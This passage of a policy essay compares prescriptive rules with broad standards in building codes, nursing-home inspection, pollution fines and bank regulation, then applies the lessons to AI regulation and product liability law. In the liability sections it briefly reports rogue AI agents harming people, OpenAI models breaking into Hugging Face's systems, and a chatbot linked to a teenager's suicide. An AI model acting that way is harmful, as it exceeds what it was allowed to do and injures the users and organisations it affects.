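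The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. British Columbia had its own leaky-building crisis, with damage usually estimated at about C$4 billion, so its prescriptive code did not ensure that anyone noticed the problem in time. But the comparison suggests that New Zealand could have avoided much of the damage under its broad code by inspecting more buildings and acting sooner on early reports.

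New Zealand made roughly that choice. Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes the system that replaced the old one in 2004 as "still performance-based but more conservative". A bill that passed its first reading on 2 July would make each party liable only for its own share of a defect, and require insurance for designers and warranties for most new homes (New Zealand Government, *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth*, 2026).

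### Grenfell Tower

Officials often prefer a word such as "adequate" to a number because specifying the number makes them uncomfortable. May cites a survey in which only 20 percent of people who help write American building codes were comfortable specifying an acceptable loss of life in a fire.

English law requires a building's external walls to "adequately resist" the spread of fire, given the building's height, use and position. Government guidance called Approved Document B suggested ways to comply. For the outer surface of a tall building, it recommended a rating called Class 0, which a product could earn in small laboratory tests of its surface. An aluminium panel with a polyethylene core could do well in these tests because the metal shielded the plastic. In a real fire, the plastic could melt, run out and burn fiercely.

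On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, spread to panels of this kind, which contractors had fitted during a refurbishment. The fire killed 72 people. In 2019 the public inquiry found that the walls had not met the legal requirement, and in September 2024 its final report explained how the panels came to be installed.

The Inquiry found that many people in the industry treated the guidance as if it were law. They looked for a Class 0 certificate without asking whether the whole wall would resist a fire. The guidance also said that "filler material" in the walls of tall buildings should be of limited combustibility. After the fire, the government said this covered the plastic core of a panel, but few designers had read it that way. At Grenfell, the architect, the contractors and the fire engineers each assumed that checking the cladding was somebody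 else's job, and the council's building control officers did not check it properly either.

The government had good reason to change the guidance as early as 2001, when panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in a large-scale test it had paid for. Officials did not publish the result, and they left Class 0 in the guidance.

The Inquiry also blamed "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation. One of them, Celotex, got its insulation through a large-scale fire test in 2014 by adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, then marketed the insulation without mentioning the boards.

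Grenfell is therefore an awkward case for supporters of both rules and standards. The walls were illegal under the broad requirement, but the more exact test in the guidance made the panels look acceptable. A supporter of standards can argue that the industry should have followed the requirement instead of the test. But companies and inspectors had wanted a test easier to apply than the word "adequately", and once the government provided one, they stopped thinking about the requirement.

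#### The ban on combustible materials

An official review by the engineer Judith Hackitt recommended in May 2018 that the law should keep specifying outcomes but make it much clearer who is responsible for achieving them. Ministers went further and banned combustible materials from the external walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes and student residences with a storey at least 18 metres above ground. The ban took effect in December 2018. Most materials in the wall must now achieve one of the top two European fire classes, with exceptions for items such as seals and window frames.

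Nobody has measured how many deaths the ban has prevented. Doing so would be hard because large cladding fires are rare and England was changing its other fire safety laws at the same time. The ban also did nothing about existing walls. By 2025 the government was monitoring more than 5,000 residential buildings that were at least 11 metres high and had unsafe cladding.

Within a year, it was obvious that the ban was under-inclusive. In November 2019, fire spread rapidly over the outside of a student residence in Bolton that was less than 18 metres high. The building was older than the ban, but a new one of the same height would have been exempt too. The Inquiry later criticised a similar height threshold in another building safety law as essentially arbitrary, and thought the likely presence of vulnerable residents was more relevant.

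In 2022 the government extended the ban to hotels and hostels. It also prohibited the most dangerous type of metal panel, which has a core like Grenfell's, on buildings of any height. The second rule is better than the first because it depends on how dangerous the material is instead of the building's height.

Over-inclusion is harder to judge. The ban prevents architects from using structural timber in the outer walls of tall blocks of flats, even behind a non-combustible surface. Supporters of timber say that a thick panel chars slowly and does not behave like polyethylene, and that it can replace steel and concrete, whose production emits more carbon. But timber does burn, and a government that had recently trusted the industry's tests had reason to be cautious. The ban also covered external blinds and shutters until 2019, when the High Court struck out that part because the government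 had not consulted properly on it.

### Inspecting nursing homes

After a series of scandals, Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes in 1987, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit that they were embarrassed by these standards when they began comparing them with American ones. The United States had more than 500 federal requirements by 1986, and most inspectors also checked state rules, which brought the total to over a thousand.

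The Braithwaites and their colleagues tested whether Australian inspectors were consistent by sending an independent inspector to nursing homes in two states during the official inspection. The sample was meant to cover 50 homes. The independent inspector and the official team, which usually had two or three members, first rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" without discussing the standards with each other. The researchers compared these ratings, then compared them again after the two sides had talked, and a third time after the home had responded.

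The two sides gave the same blind rating for "homelike environment" in 88 percent of homes, and in 94 percent after they talked. The reliability coefficient for a home's total score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency. *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services* (Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1991) put the ratings through 19 tests in all. The results raised doubts about some of the standards but strongly supported them in general.

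The American figures look far worse:

| American study | Homes | Agreement on violations | Gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | 8% of 437 violations cited by both teams | About 30 days |
| Tennessee | 21 | 25% of the official team's citations repeated by the second team | One day |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | 58% cited by both teams | None |

These percentages are not directly comparable with Australia's. The Australian figure counts every standard, including those that both sides thought the home had met, while the American figures count only violations. Suppose two American teams check 500 requirements and each cites 20, of which 10 are the same. They agree on 10 of the 30 requirements that either team cited, or 33 percent. They also agree that the home met the other 470, so on the Australian measure they agree on 480 of 500, or 96 percent.

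The way the researchers counted therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Fewer than half of the Australian ratings were "met" on 12 of the 31 standards, and the inspectors agreed about failures as often as about passes. Timing doesn't explain the whole difference either. In Wisconsin and Tennessee, the second team found more violations than the first, although the homes had had time to correct some violations.

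#### How more rules produced less certainty

The Braithwaites also observed more than a hundred inspections in the two countries. American inspectors could not remember hundreds of requirements, so they looked for signs of bad care and then searched for a rule to cite. Two inspectors who saw the same problem might cite different rules, or one might cite three and the other one. Inspectors marked most of the remaining requirements as met without discussing them. One team found food problems so serious that they needed a specialist, so it passed the home on every dietary requirement. The specialist came two weeks later and failed the home on many of those requirements.

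Each new requirement was meant to narrow inspectors' discretion, but a longer list gave them more choice of what to enforce. It also gave homes more chances to comply with a rule's wording without serving its purpose. When inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, managers could raise the count by having sleeping residents wheeled into the room.

An Australian inspection team could discuss all 31 standards. It listed the good and bad evidence for each and had to explain its ratings to the home's managers, so it could not easily skip one. Inspectors asked residents what they thought, which made vague words more definite. For example, two inspectors can usually agree on whether residents like the food, even if they may never agree on what good food is. The homes knew what to expect because 93 percent of their directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards.

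#### Objections

American regulators thought the Australian standards too vague to enforce, as the Australian government's own lawyers had at first. A more technical objection is that inspectors have more ways to disagree when a system has more categories. The Braithwaites accept this but reply that it is no comfort to a nursing-home owner who has received an inconsistent rating. They also concede that their hypothesis "may simply not be true", because all the studies were small and had design flaws. Their fieldwork suggested that inspectors in different Australian states were less consistent with one another, but the study did not test this.

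The most serious problem is that inspectors can agree and still be wrong. American inspectors watched nurses give out medicines and often found errors in 10 percent of cases or more. Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors because they did not watch. The Braithwaites describe Australia's first inspections as good at finding the problems that "shallow digging" could expose.

Australia replaced the system with accreditation in the late 1990s. *Harmful consequences of bureaucratic rigour* (Sturmberg and Gainsford, 2019) criticised an overwhelming focus on documents at the expense of residents' wellbeing, and in 2021 a royal commission found that substandard care was widespread. We can infer little from this about the inspections of 1987, but it shows that a country can fairly quickly lose a good way of applying broad standards.

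### What AI regulators would need

All three countries used broad wording, so the different results probably depended more on who applied it and what they could see. Australia's inspectors worked for the government. In New Zealand, a developer could choose who approved its building, and the federal AI bills in the United States would similarly let developers choose their private evaluators. May (2007) warned in *Regulatory regimes and accountability* that gaps in accountability can lead to subtle forms of regulatory capture. The European Union is better placed, at least in law, because the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it itself.

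Inspectors also need evidence soon enough to act on it. A nursing-home resident can complain about lunch the same day, while a wall may take years to rot. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* identifies weak feedback from local authorities as part of New Zealand's failure. The delay varies for AI products. A log can show a break-in within hours, but a hiring tool may reject good applicants for years before anyone notices a pattern.

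Zuccollo and Hensen discuss allowing, say, 1,000 houses of a new design and watching how they perform before approving more. They think this is unworkable because the trial would take too long. Such a trial would suit many AI products better, since a developer can limit the number of users and switch the product off remotely, but it would still miss very rare kinds of misuse.

Early evidence is no use if officials ignore it, as they did after the 2001 cladding test. Ignoring it is particularly dangerous under the EU AI Act, which presumes that companies comply if they follow official technical standards. If one of those standards contains a test as poor as Class 0, companies will have a legal as well as a practical reason to rely on it. The Commission should therefore be ready to withdraw a standard quickly, and developers should have to report evidence that a product can pass the test and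 still be dangerous.

Broad duties for frontier models have one advantage that New Zealand's code lacked, which is that there are so few leading developers that a regulator could discuss each requirement with all of them, as Australian officials did with nursing homes. Schuett and colleagues' plan also depends on officials who can judge a safety case. Having two teams separately assess the same case would test whether they can, and the same method would test a bright line.

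The two teams could agree and still be wrong, because both might accept a well-written safety case for a model with a dangerous ability that neither had looked for. At least one team would have to test the model itself to avoid the Australian inspectors' mistake with medicines.

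## Do fixed penalties produce better compliance?

Even if two teams of inspectors agree that a company has broken a rule, the company has little reason to change unless a penalty follows. Penalties vary in certainty, speed and size. Supporters of automatic penalties expect them to be more certain and quicker, because no official has to decide whether to punish or how much.

### Certainty, speed and size

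Most research on deterrence concerns ordinary crime. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). According to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, his main finding was that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the punishment does. A 2024 review by the research company NSI also ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important, followed by its speed and then its size.

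Nagin's finding is about the chance of being caught, and much of his evidence comes from policing. There is weaker evidence that people respond to a higher chance of being punished if caught. An automatic fine makes punishment more likely once a regulator knows about a breach, but it does not help the regulator find one.

The evidence that quick penalties improve compliance is mixed. Under a scheme in Hawaii, people on probation were nearly certain to get a short jail stay soon after each failed drug test or missed appointment. In the first trial, new arrests fell by more than half. But when Lattimore and colleagues (2016) tested the scheme on more than 1,500 people in four other states, it worked no better overall than ordinary probation.

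Companies may respond differently from people on probation because they can employ staff to calculate the cost of a breach. *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?* (Treves, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of polluting plants, which generally complied more when sanctions became more likely. Studies of the size of fines had mixed results. In a laboratory experiment on compliance with regulations, Friesen (2012) found that raising the fine deterred people more than an equivalent rise in the chance of paying it, the opposite of the usual result. The evidence that the likelihood of a penalty deters more than its size is therefore weaker for companies than for burglars.

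### Mandatory fines for water pollution

The closest real test of automatic penalties comes from water pollution. American factories and sewage plants need a permit that limits each pollutant they discharge, and they must test their own wastewater and report the results. Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, found that these reports revealed 95 percent of recorded violations in California. These conditions suit an automatic fine because violations are easy to detect and the limits are numerical.

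#### New Jersey

New Jersey passed the first such law in 1990 and began applying it in July 1991. A plant owes at least $1,000 for each "serious" violation, which means exceeding a limit by 20 percent for a hazardous pollutant or 40 percent for any other. Plants that break their limits repeatedly owe at least $5,000 per violation. The statute, as published by FindLaw, fixes only these minimums and lets the state charge more.

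Coyne and Metzger (2004), in *Mandatory Minimum Penalties*, counted 1,446 violations of pollution limits in 1992 and 184 in 2000, a fall of 87 percent. They wrote for an advocacy group that wanted other states to copy the mandatory penalty law. They had no complete figures from before it took effect, so violations may already have been falling.

Enforcement also changed during those years. A new governor cut the environmental department's budget by 10 percent in 1994 and abolished the office of the environmental prosecutor. Inspections of plants that discharge into rivers and other surface water fell from 2,550 in 1992 to 1,015 in 2000. With fewer inspections, a plant could file a false report with less risk of being caught, so part of the reported improvement may not have been real.

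Later official figures show a smaller decline. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *2008 Annual Report of the Clean Water Enforcement Act* (2009) lists 847 serious violations for 1992 and 289 for 2008, a fall of 66 percent. Coyne and Metzger reported that serious violations had dropped by 87 percent by 2000, which would leave about 110. Unless the two sources' counting methods differ, serious violations more than doubled over the next eight years under the same law.

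#### California

California fined about 1 percent of violations in 1996–97. Starting in 2000, state law required a fine of at least $3,000 for each serious violation and for each minor violation after the third within six months. Coyne and Metzger reported early success, with violations falling from 7,463 in 2000 to 5,002 in 2001.

But the regulators weren't collecting most of the fines. Treves and colleagues report that by 2007 the regulators had a backlog of more than 12,000 violations at over 450 facilities. Kang and Silveira calculated that a sewage plant that committed a violation in 2000–02 had only a 42 percent chance of receiving a penalty within four years. The penalties averaged about $3,280, close to the legal minimum. California had fixed the size of the penalty without making it certain or quick, so in Korobkin's terms the rule had become more like a standard.

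In 2008 the state began clearing the backlog by offering polluters a simple settlement, and by March 2009 it had dealt with 99 percent of the cases. This makes a useful experiment because the chance of paying rose sharply while the $3,000 minimum fine did not change. Private companies responded by filing far fewer late reports, which had carried that fine since 2004. Municipal sewage plants showed no such drop, but they had filed fewer late reports to begin with.

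The effect on pollution was much weaker. Treves and colleagues compared California's municipal plants with a weighted combination of plants in 33 other states. They found no effect on ammonia, solids or waste that uses up oxygen in the water. Bacteria and other pathogens appeared to fall, but the change could easily have been chance (p = 0.12).

Kang and Silveira's figures look better. The average sewage plant's violations fell from 1.39 a quarter in 2002–05 to 1.10 in 2009–14. However, in the middle of that period California introduced a computer system for tracking violations and opened a statewide enforcement office. Some plants also expanded or installed better treatment, and the state became much drier. Kang and Silveira allowed for many of these changes but did not compare California with other states, so Treves and colleagues provide the better evidence of the fines' effect.

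Cost is the most likely explanation for the weak effect. Filing a report on time costs little, but making water cleaner may require a new plant. "You can't do anything in wastewater for $3,000," one operator told Treves and colleagues. Another city budgeted about $30,000 a year for fines. Paso Robles paid nearly $1 million between 2004 and 2016 while its violations rose from about 10 a year to more than 100, and it came into compliance only after a $49 million upgrade. Much of the problem was salt from residents' water softeners, which the plant could not control.

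Accumulated fines sometimes improved compliance. Pismo Beach, a city of about 8,000 people, incurred roughly $375,000 in fines over five years, along with a lot of bad press. It completed a $14 million overhaul in 2006 and had far fewer violations afterward. One plant operator urged regulators to impose a fine so that the city council would approve money for upgrades.

If AI developers respond in the same way, a modest automatic fine could get them to file incident reports on time, but it would be much less likely to make them delay a profitable model.

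### Fines that officials choose

Regulators can also build a reputation for strictness without any automatic penalty. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional discretionary fine for water pollution by a paper mill reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill, presumably because their managers concluded that the regulator had become tougher. Shimshack and Ward (2008) later found that fines could substantially reduce discharges even in an industry that mostly complied already.

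This is a larger effect than anyone has demonstrated for the mandatory fines in New Jersey or California, but the comparison isn't fair to mandatory fines. Paper mills are private businesses, whereas California's evidence on pollution comes from public sewage plants whose budgets depend on councils and voters. Discretionary fines also tend to be larger. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL), state penalties under the Clean Water Act averaged $12,901 in 2012–21 and federal ones $89,039. An additional fine probably also has the most effect where fines are rare, because managers would learn little from a tenth fine in the same year.

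Kang and Silveira estimated the value of discretion by modeling how California's regulators and sewage plants respond to each other, then changing the rules in the model. If every plant had faced the same schedule of penalties, violations would have fallen by about 6 percent, but regulators would have imposed more in penalties overall. Plants that posed a high threat to water quality would have committed more violations, because regulators could no longer single them out. With a flat penalty per violation, regulators would have needed 10 percent more in total penalties to keep compliance the same.

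These gains from discretion are modest. Kang and Silveira's model predicts that violations would fall by half and penalties would rise by 77 percent if the regulator cared a great deal about clean water and found enforcement almost costless. This suggests that a regulator's willingness to act affects compliance more than the freedom to adjust each fine. A legislature that distrusts its AI regulator could reasonably give up some flexibility to make enforcement more certain.

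### Automatic measures against failing banks

American banking law has gone further than water law in replacing discretion with fixed rules. During the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls below set levels. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the government's insurance fund have to.

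The table gives the levels for one of the main measures, total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets. The lowest category uses a simpler ratio.

| Category | Capital | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth and generally stop paying dividends |
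| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The regulator must also take at least one stronger measure, such as making the bank sell shares or replace managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must normally put the bank under outside control within 90 days |

This system mainly protects an insurance fund, and its regulator measures a company's finances rather than the danger of its products. Although it is not product safety law, it is useful here because Congress designed it specifically to stop officials from waiting too long.

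The financial crisis tested the system severely. In a 2011 report, *Bank Regulation*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every failed bank that had gone through prompt corrective action because of low capital caused the fund a loss. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it.

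The main weakness was the trigger, reported capital, which falls only after a bank admits that its loans have gone bad. By then its problems may be years old. GAO found that supervisors had usually noticed trouble before capital crossed a threshold, but that their discretionary measures had mixed results and sometimes came too late. It recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that would force them to act earlier. The problem persists. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed in March 2023.

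Regulators told GAO that the system had benefits, including orderly closures and an incentive for banks to hold more capital. Nobody knows how many banks would have failed without it. But its record is a reason not to tie an automatic penalty for an AI system to deaths or financial damage, because that trigger, though precise, would come too late. Regulators could act earlier if the trigger were a break-in during testing or a safety fault that the developer had left unrepaired for a month.

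### Precise and vague duties in experiments

In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, Feldman and Teichman (2009) gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States different versions of a hypothetical situation, all with the same expected penalty. In some versions the law was clear but enforcement was unreliable, and in others it was uncertain what the law meant. The students were less willing to comply when the law itself was unclear. People who want to do something can easily persuade themselves that a vague law allows it.

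Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, gave people a document to edit. The instructions were either general or detailed, and some also appealed to good faith, warned of monitoring, or did both. People given detailed instructions did better work than people given a vague standard. The researchers had expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to improve compliance but harm the quality of the work, because people would do only what the instructions required. They thought the result applied to tasks in which people need guidance.

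AI safety is a task of that kind for a small developer, but the finding applies only if someone can write good instructions. The researchers knew what a well-edited document looked like, whereas regulators know much less about how to make a frontier model safe.

Experienced professionals can also use a rule's precision to defeat its purpose. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked finance executives to decide how a company should report a lease. Executives given a precise rule were more likely than those given a general principle to choose the treatment that flattered the company. With a numerical threshold, they could defend an aggressive choice by pointing out that it fell on the permitted side. AI developers have expert lawyers and engineers, so they probably resemble the executives more than the students.

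### When a fine becomes a price

A small fixed fine can make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied late pick-ups at ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late. Lateness about doubled in those centres over the next few weeks, but not in the other four. Parents went on coming late after the six centres dropped the fine.

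The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them think of the extra time as a service they were buying. The study was small, and a fine of $100 would no doubt have had a different effect. A large AI company may feel less guilt than a parent, but it worries about its reputation. If the law sets a low fine for a breach, the company can describe the breach as minor and settled.

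The company can also work out whether to pay. The expected fine is:

expected fine = chance of detection × chance that officials then impose the fine × size of the fine

In a hypothetical case, a developer finds a safety fault just before releasing a model. Repairing it would take 60 days and cost $5 million a day in lost profit, or $300 million in all. The fine for releasing the model unrepaired is $50 million. The regulator has a 40 percent chance of detecting the fault and, if it does, a 75 percent chance of imposing the fine. The expected fine is therefore $15 million, so the developer gains an average of $285 million by releasing the model unrepaired. Even if the fine were certain, the developer would gain $250 million.

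A start-up that would lose only $100,000 a day, or $6 million in all, by repairing the fault would repair it to avoid the same expected fine of $15 million. The fixed fine therefore deters only the small company. A daily penalty of $1 million, the most that the FRONTIER Act would charge for several breaches, wouldn't deter a company earning $5 million a day either. A fine set as a share of turnover, as the European Union's ceilings are, at least grows with the company.

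To remove the large developer's gain, the fine would have to be $1 billion, which is $300 million divided by the 30 percent chance of paying it. If the company expected to pay three years later and discounted future costs by 10 percent a year, the fine would have to be about $1.33 billion. Better detection would allow a much smaller fine. If the regulator raised the chance of paying promptly to 90 percent, $333 million would be enough.

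It is sometimes acceptable for a company to pay the penalty and carry on. If a fault would cause only $20 million of harm, a delay costing $300 million would waste money, and the law could charge the company for the harm instead. This reasoning fails when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, because the company couldn't pay a fine that matched the damage.

#### Penalties too severe to use

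Raising the fine from $50 million to $1 billion may also make officials reluctant to impose it, just as they might hesitate under Russell's proposal to withdraw a chatbot over one libel.

| Fine | Chance of detection | Chance that officials impose it | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 75% | $15 million |
| $1 billion | 40% | 75% | $300 million |
| $1 billion | 40% | 3% | $12 million |

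In the last row, a fine 20 times as large deters the company less than the original one. This would happen only if officials were extremely reluctant to impose the larger fine, since it has the higher expected value as long as they impose it in at least one of every 26 cases they detect. But a $1 billion fine was only just enough to remove the developer's gain. If officials imposed it even slightly less than 75 percent of the time, releasing the faulty model would be profitable again.

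At the end of 1955, after an unusually deadly year on the roads, Connecticut's governor announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days, even for a first offence. Traffic deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the policy. Campbell and Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, pointed out that deaths would probably have fallen anyway after such a bad year. They also found that more people drove while their licences were suspended, and that courts began acquitting a larger share of the drivers charged with speeding. Because the suspension was automatic, judges who thought it too harsh could avoid it only by not convicting.

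California's water regulators gave the small ski town of Soda Springs three extensions to meet new limits, which Treves and colleagues think may have spared it $960,000 or more in mandatory fines. The town used the time to complete a $19.5 million upgrade of its treatment plant and then complied consistently. The extensions were probably a good decision, but they made even a mandatory penalty depend on officials' judgment.

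A schedule of rising penalties would reduce both problems. American air pollution regulators already inspect repeat offenders more often and fine them more heavily until they fix the cause. An AI law could set the fines in advance at a moderate share of the model's revenue for a first breach and several times as much if the developer left the same fault unrepaired. Officials would have less reason to avoid imposing the first fine, and a large company could not count on paying only that amount indefinitely.

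## Liability that is certain and liability that depends on fault

Liability makes a company pay the people it has harmed, whereas a fine goes to the state. In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration made liability its preferred way of keeping AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

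It is far from clear that developers are liable under existing American law for harm their AI agents cause. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for damage by a rogue agent, or how careful a developer has to be. A user's instructions also shape what an agent does, so the developer and the user can each blame the other. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents and remedy any harm, but did not specify what would happen if they refused. Stanciuc reported a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, while "no one could be liable under current law".

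Legislators could tell developers in advance that they will pay for harm, or that they will pay only if they were careless.

### How each rule changes a developer's incentives

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI agent does $20 million of harm a year to other people. A filter costing $5 million a year would reduce the harm to $8 million. If every victim sues and the courts make no mistakes, the developer's annual costs are:

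| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $20 million | $5 million |
| Strict liability for all harm | $20 million | $13 million |

The developer installs the filter under either rule. Under negligence, it then owes nothing because it has taken reasonable care, so the victims bear the remaining $8 million. Under strict liability, the developer bears that $8 million.

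This affects whether the agent is worth selling. If it earns $10 million a year before these costs, the developer makes a profit of $5 million under negligence but loses $3 million under strict liability. Under strict liability, it would have to raise the price or withdraw the agent. That is a good result if the agent is worth no more to the public than the $10 million it earns. But if customers get another $6 million of value that they don't pay for, the public is $3 million better off with the agent, and strict liability may remove a useful product from the market.

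Strict liability also rewards precautions that only the developer knows about. Suppose its engineers could prevent $3 million of the remaining harm by changing the training at a cost of $1 million. A court that has never heard of this change won't call the company careless for omitting it, so under negligence the company has no financial reason to make it. Under strict liability, the change saves the company $2 million.

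Weil made a similar argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When courts decide whether a company was careless, they tend to ask whether it left out a known safety measure, and rarely ask whether it should have built or released the system at all. With the most advanced AI, nobody may know how to make the system safe. Weil therefore proposes that courts treat training and deploying such systems as "abnormally dangerous" activities. People who use explosives already fall under this category and must pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were.

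### Why "strict" product liability needs a judgment

Product liability is usually narrower than the strict liability in the example, because the injured person must prove a defect. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how American courts came to judge defects. When they developed strict product liability in the mid-twentieth century, a typical case involved a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. In 1965 the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, adopted a test based on what an ordinary consumer would consider unreasonably dangerous.

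Later claimants increasingly sued over products that matched their designs. Most courts now decide these cases with some form of "risk-utility" test, which weighs the design's advantages against its dangers. A new Restatement in 1998 also required claimants to identify a reasonable alternative design, but few courts have adopted that requirement.

The risk-utility test brings design cases close to negligence. In the example, a developer that had installed the filter could argue that no better design was worth its cost. If the court agreed, it would find no defect, and the developer would not owe the remaining $8 million even though its liability was nominally strict.

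Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who is working on the American Law Institute's AI liability project, warned of the opposite danger in July 2026. The 1998 Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design. An airbag that opens when its specification requires has no such defect, even if a passenger gets hurt. But the developer of an AI safety filter intends it to stop harmful content, so every harmful answer that gets through departs from the design, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises companies for adding safety measures that sometimes fail.

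Geistfeld would return to what he considers the original meaning of the 1965 test and ask whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. If a developer had warned them adequately about the remaining dangers, one harmful answer would not prove a defect. This would remove the penalty for adding a filter, but a jury would have to decide what people expect of a technology that changes every few months. The test is also hard to apply when the victim did not buy the product. Hugging Face had not bought the OpenAI models that broke into its systems, and it had no reason to read a warning about them.

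Claimants must also persuade a court that an AI system is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a chatbot and died by suicide. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court let her product liability claim proceed because the app could count as a product and she was challenging its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

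### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU updated its 1985 product liability law in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from an update, or from its failure to supply a necessary update.

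The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive makes this easier. A claimant who has presented a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

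Under the last of these presumptions, breach of a regulatory rule can help establish liability. Suppose a law requires robot lawnmowers to stop whenever a person comes within a metre. If a mower that doesn't stop injures a child, the family can prove the breach by measuring distance, and the court will presume a defect. It will also presume that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. The manufacturer can try to rebut both presumptions. If the manufacturer had only missed a filing deadline, that breach would not help the family, because filing deadlines don't protect against this kind of injury.

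For many AI systems, the presumption will have little effect at first, because claimants cannot rely on a breach of the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules until those rules apply. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a system's accuracy was "appropriate" before applying the presumption. The Directive therefore makes liability more predictable only where the safety rule is already clear.

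Several other limits matter for AI:

- Only individuals can claim. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A company that an AI agent has hacked must rely on other law, as must a person whose only complaint is discrimination or lost money.
- A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Countries may restrict this defence, which could be valuable to AI developers because nobody fully understands how their models work.
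- The Directive does not set the amount of compensation, which courts assess under national law.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped people who had to prove fault, but the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company. National judges must still interpret existing law to fit the Directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to sue the state for failing to act. Long delays have happened before, as when France adopted the 1985 rules in 1998, ten years late.

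### American proposals

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is the strictest of the main proposals in the United States. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reported that chatbot providers would have a duty to prevent injury to users and could be liable even if they took all reasonable care. The bill also covers businesses that distribute chatbots. It passed its first committee by five votes to one in October 2026 and was awaiting a second committee in mid-November.

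If courts applied that duty literally, they would spend less time on defects and more on causation. A company would argue that the user's decision, not the chatbot's advice, caused the injury. The bill sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation of its specific requirements but leaves compensation for injuries to the courts.

Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would charge generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, including offences against children. The amount is fixed, but whether a company owes it is a matter of judgment, because the company can defend itself by showing that it made reasonable efforts.

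The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would declare frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers. It would keep the existing tests for a defect and give courts a long list of factors to consider, including whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time and whether testers were independent. Developers could not argue in their defense that the model had acted autonomously, and complying with a regulation would not by itself defeat a claim.

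The model bill would also make every company whose conduct contributed to the harm liable for the full loss. An injured patient could recover the full amount from a hospital that used the AI model, and the hospital could then seek a share from the developer. This protects the patient if one company is bankrupt, but it can leave the solvent company paying most of the damages, as New Zealand's councils found with leaky homes.

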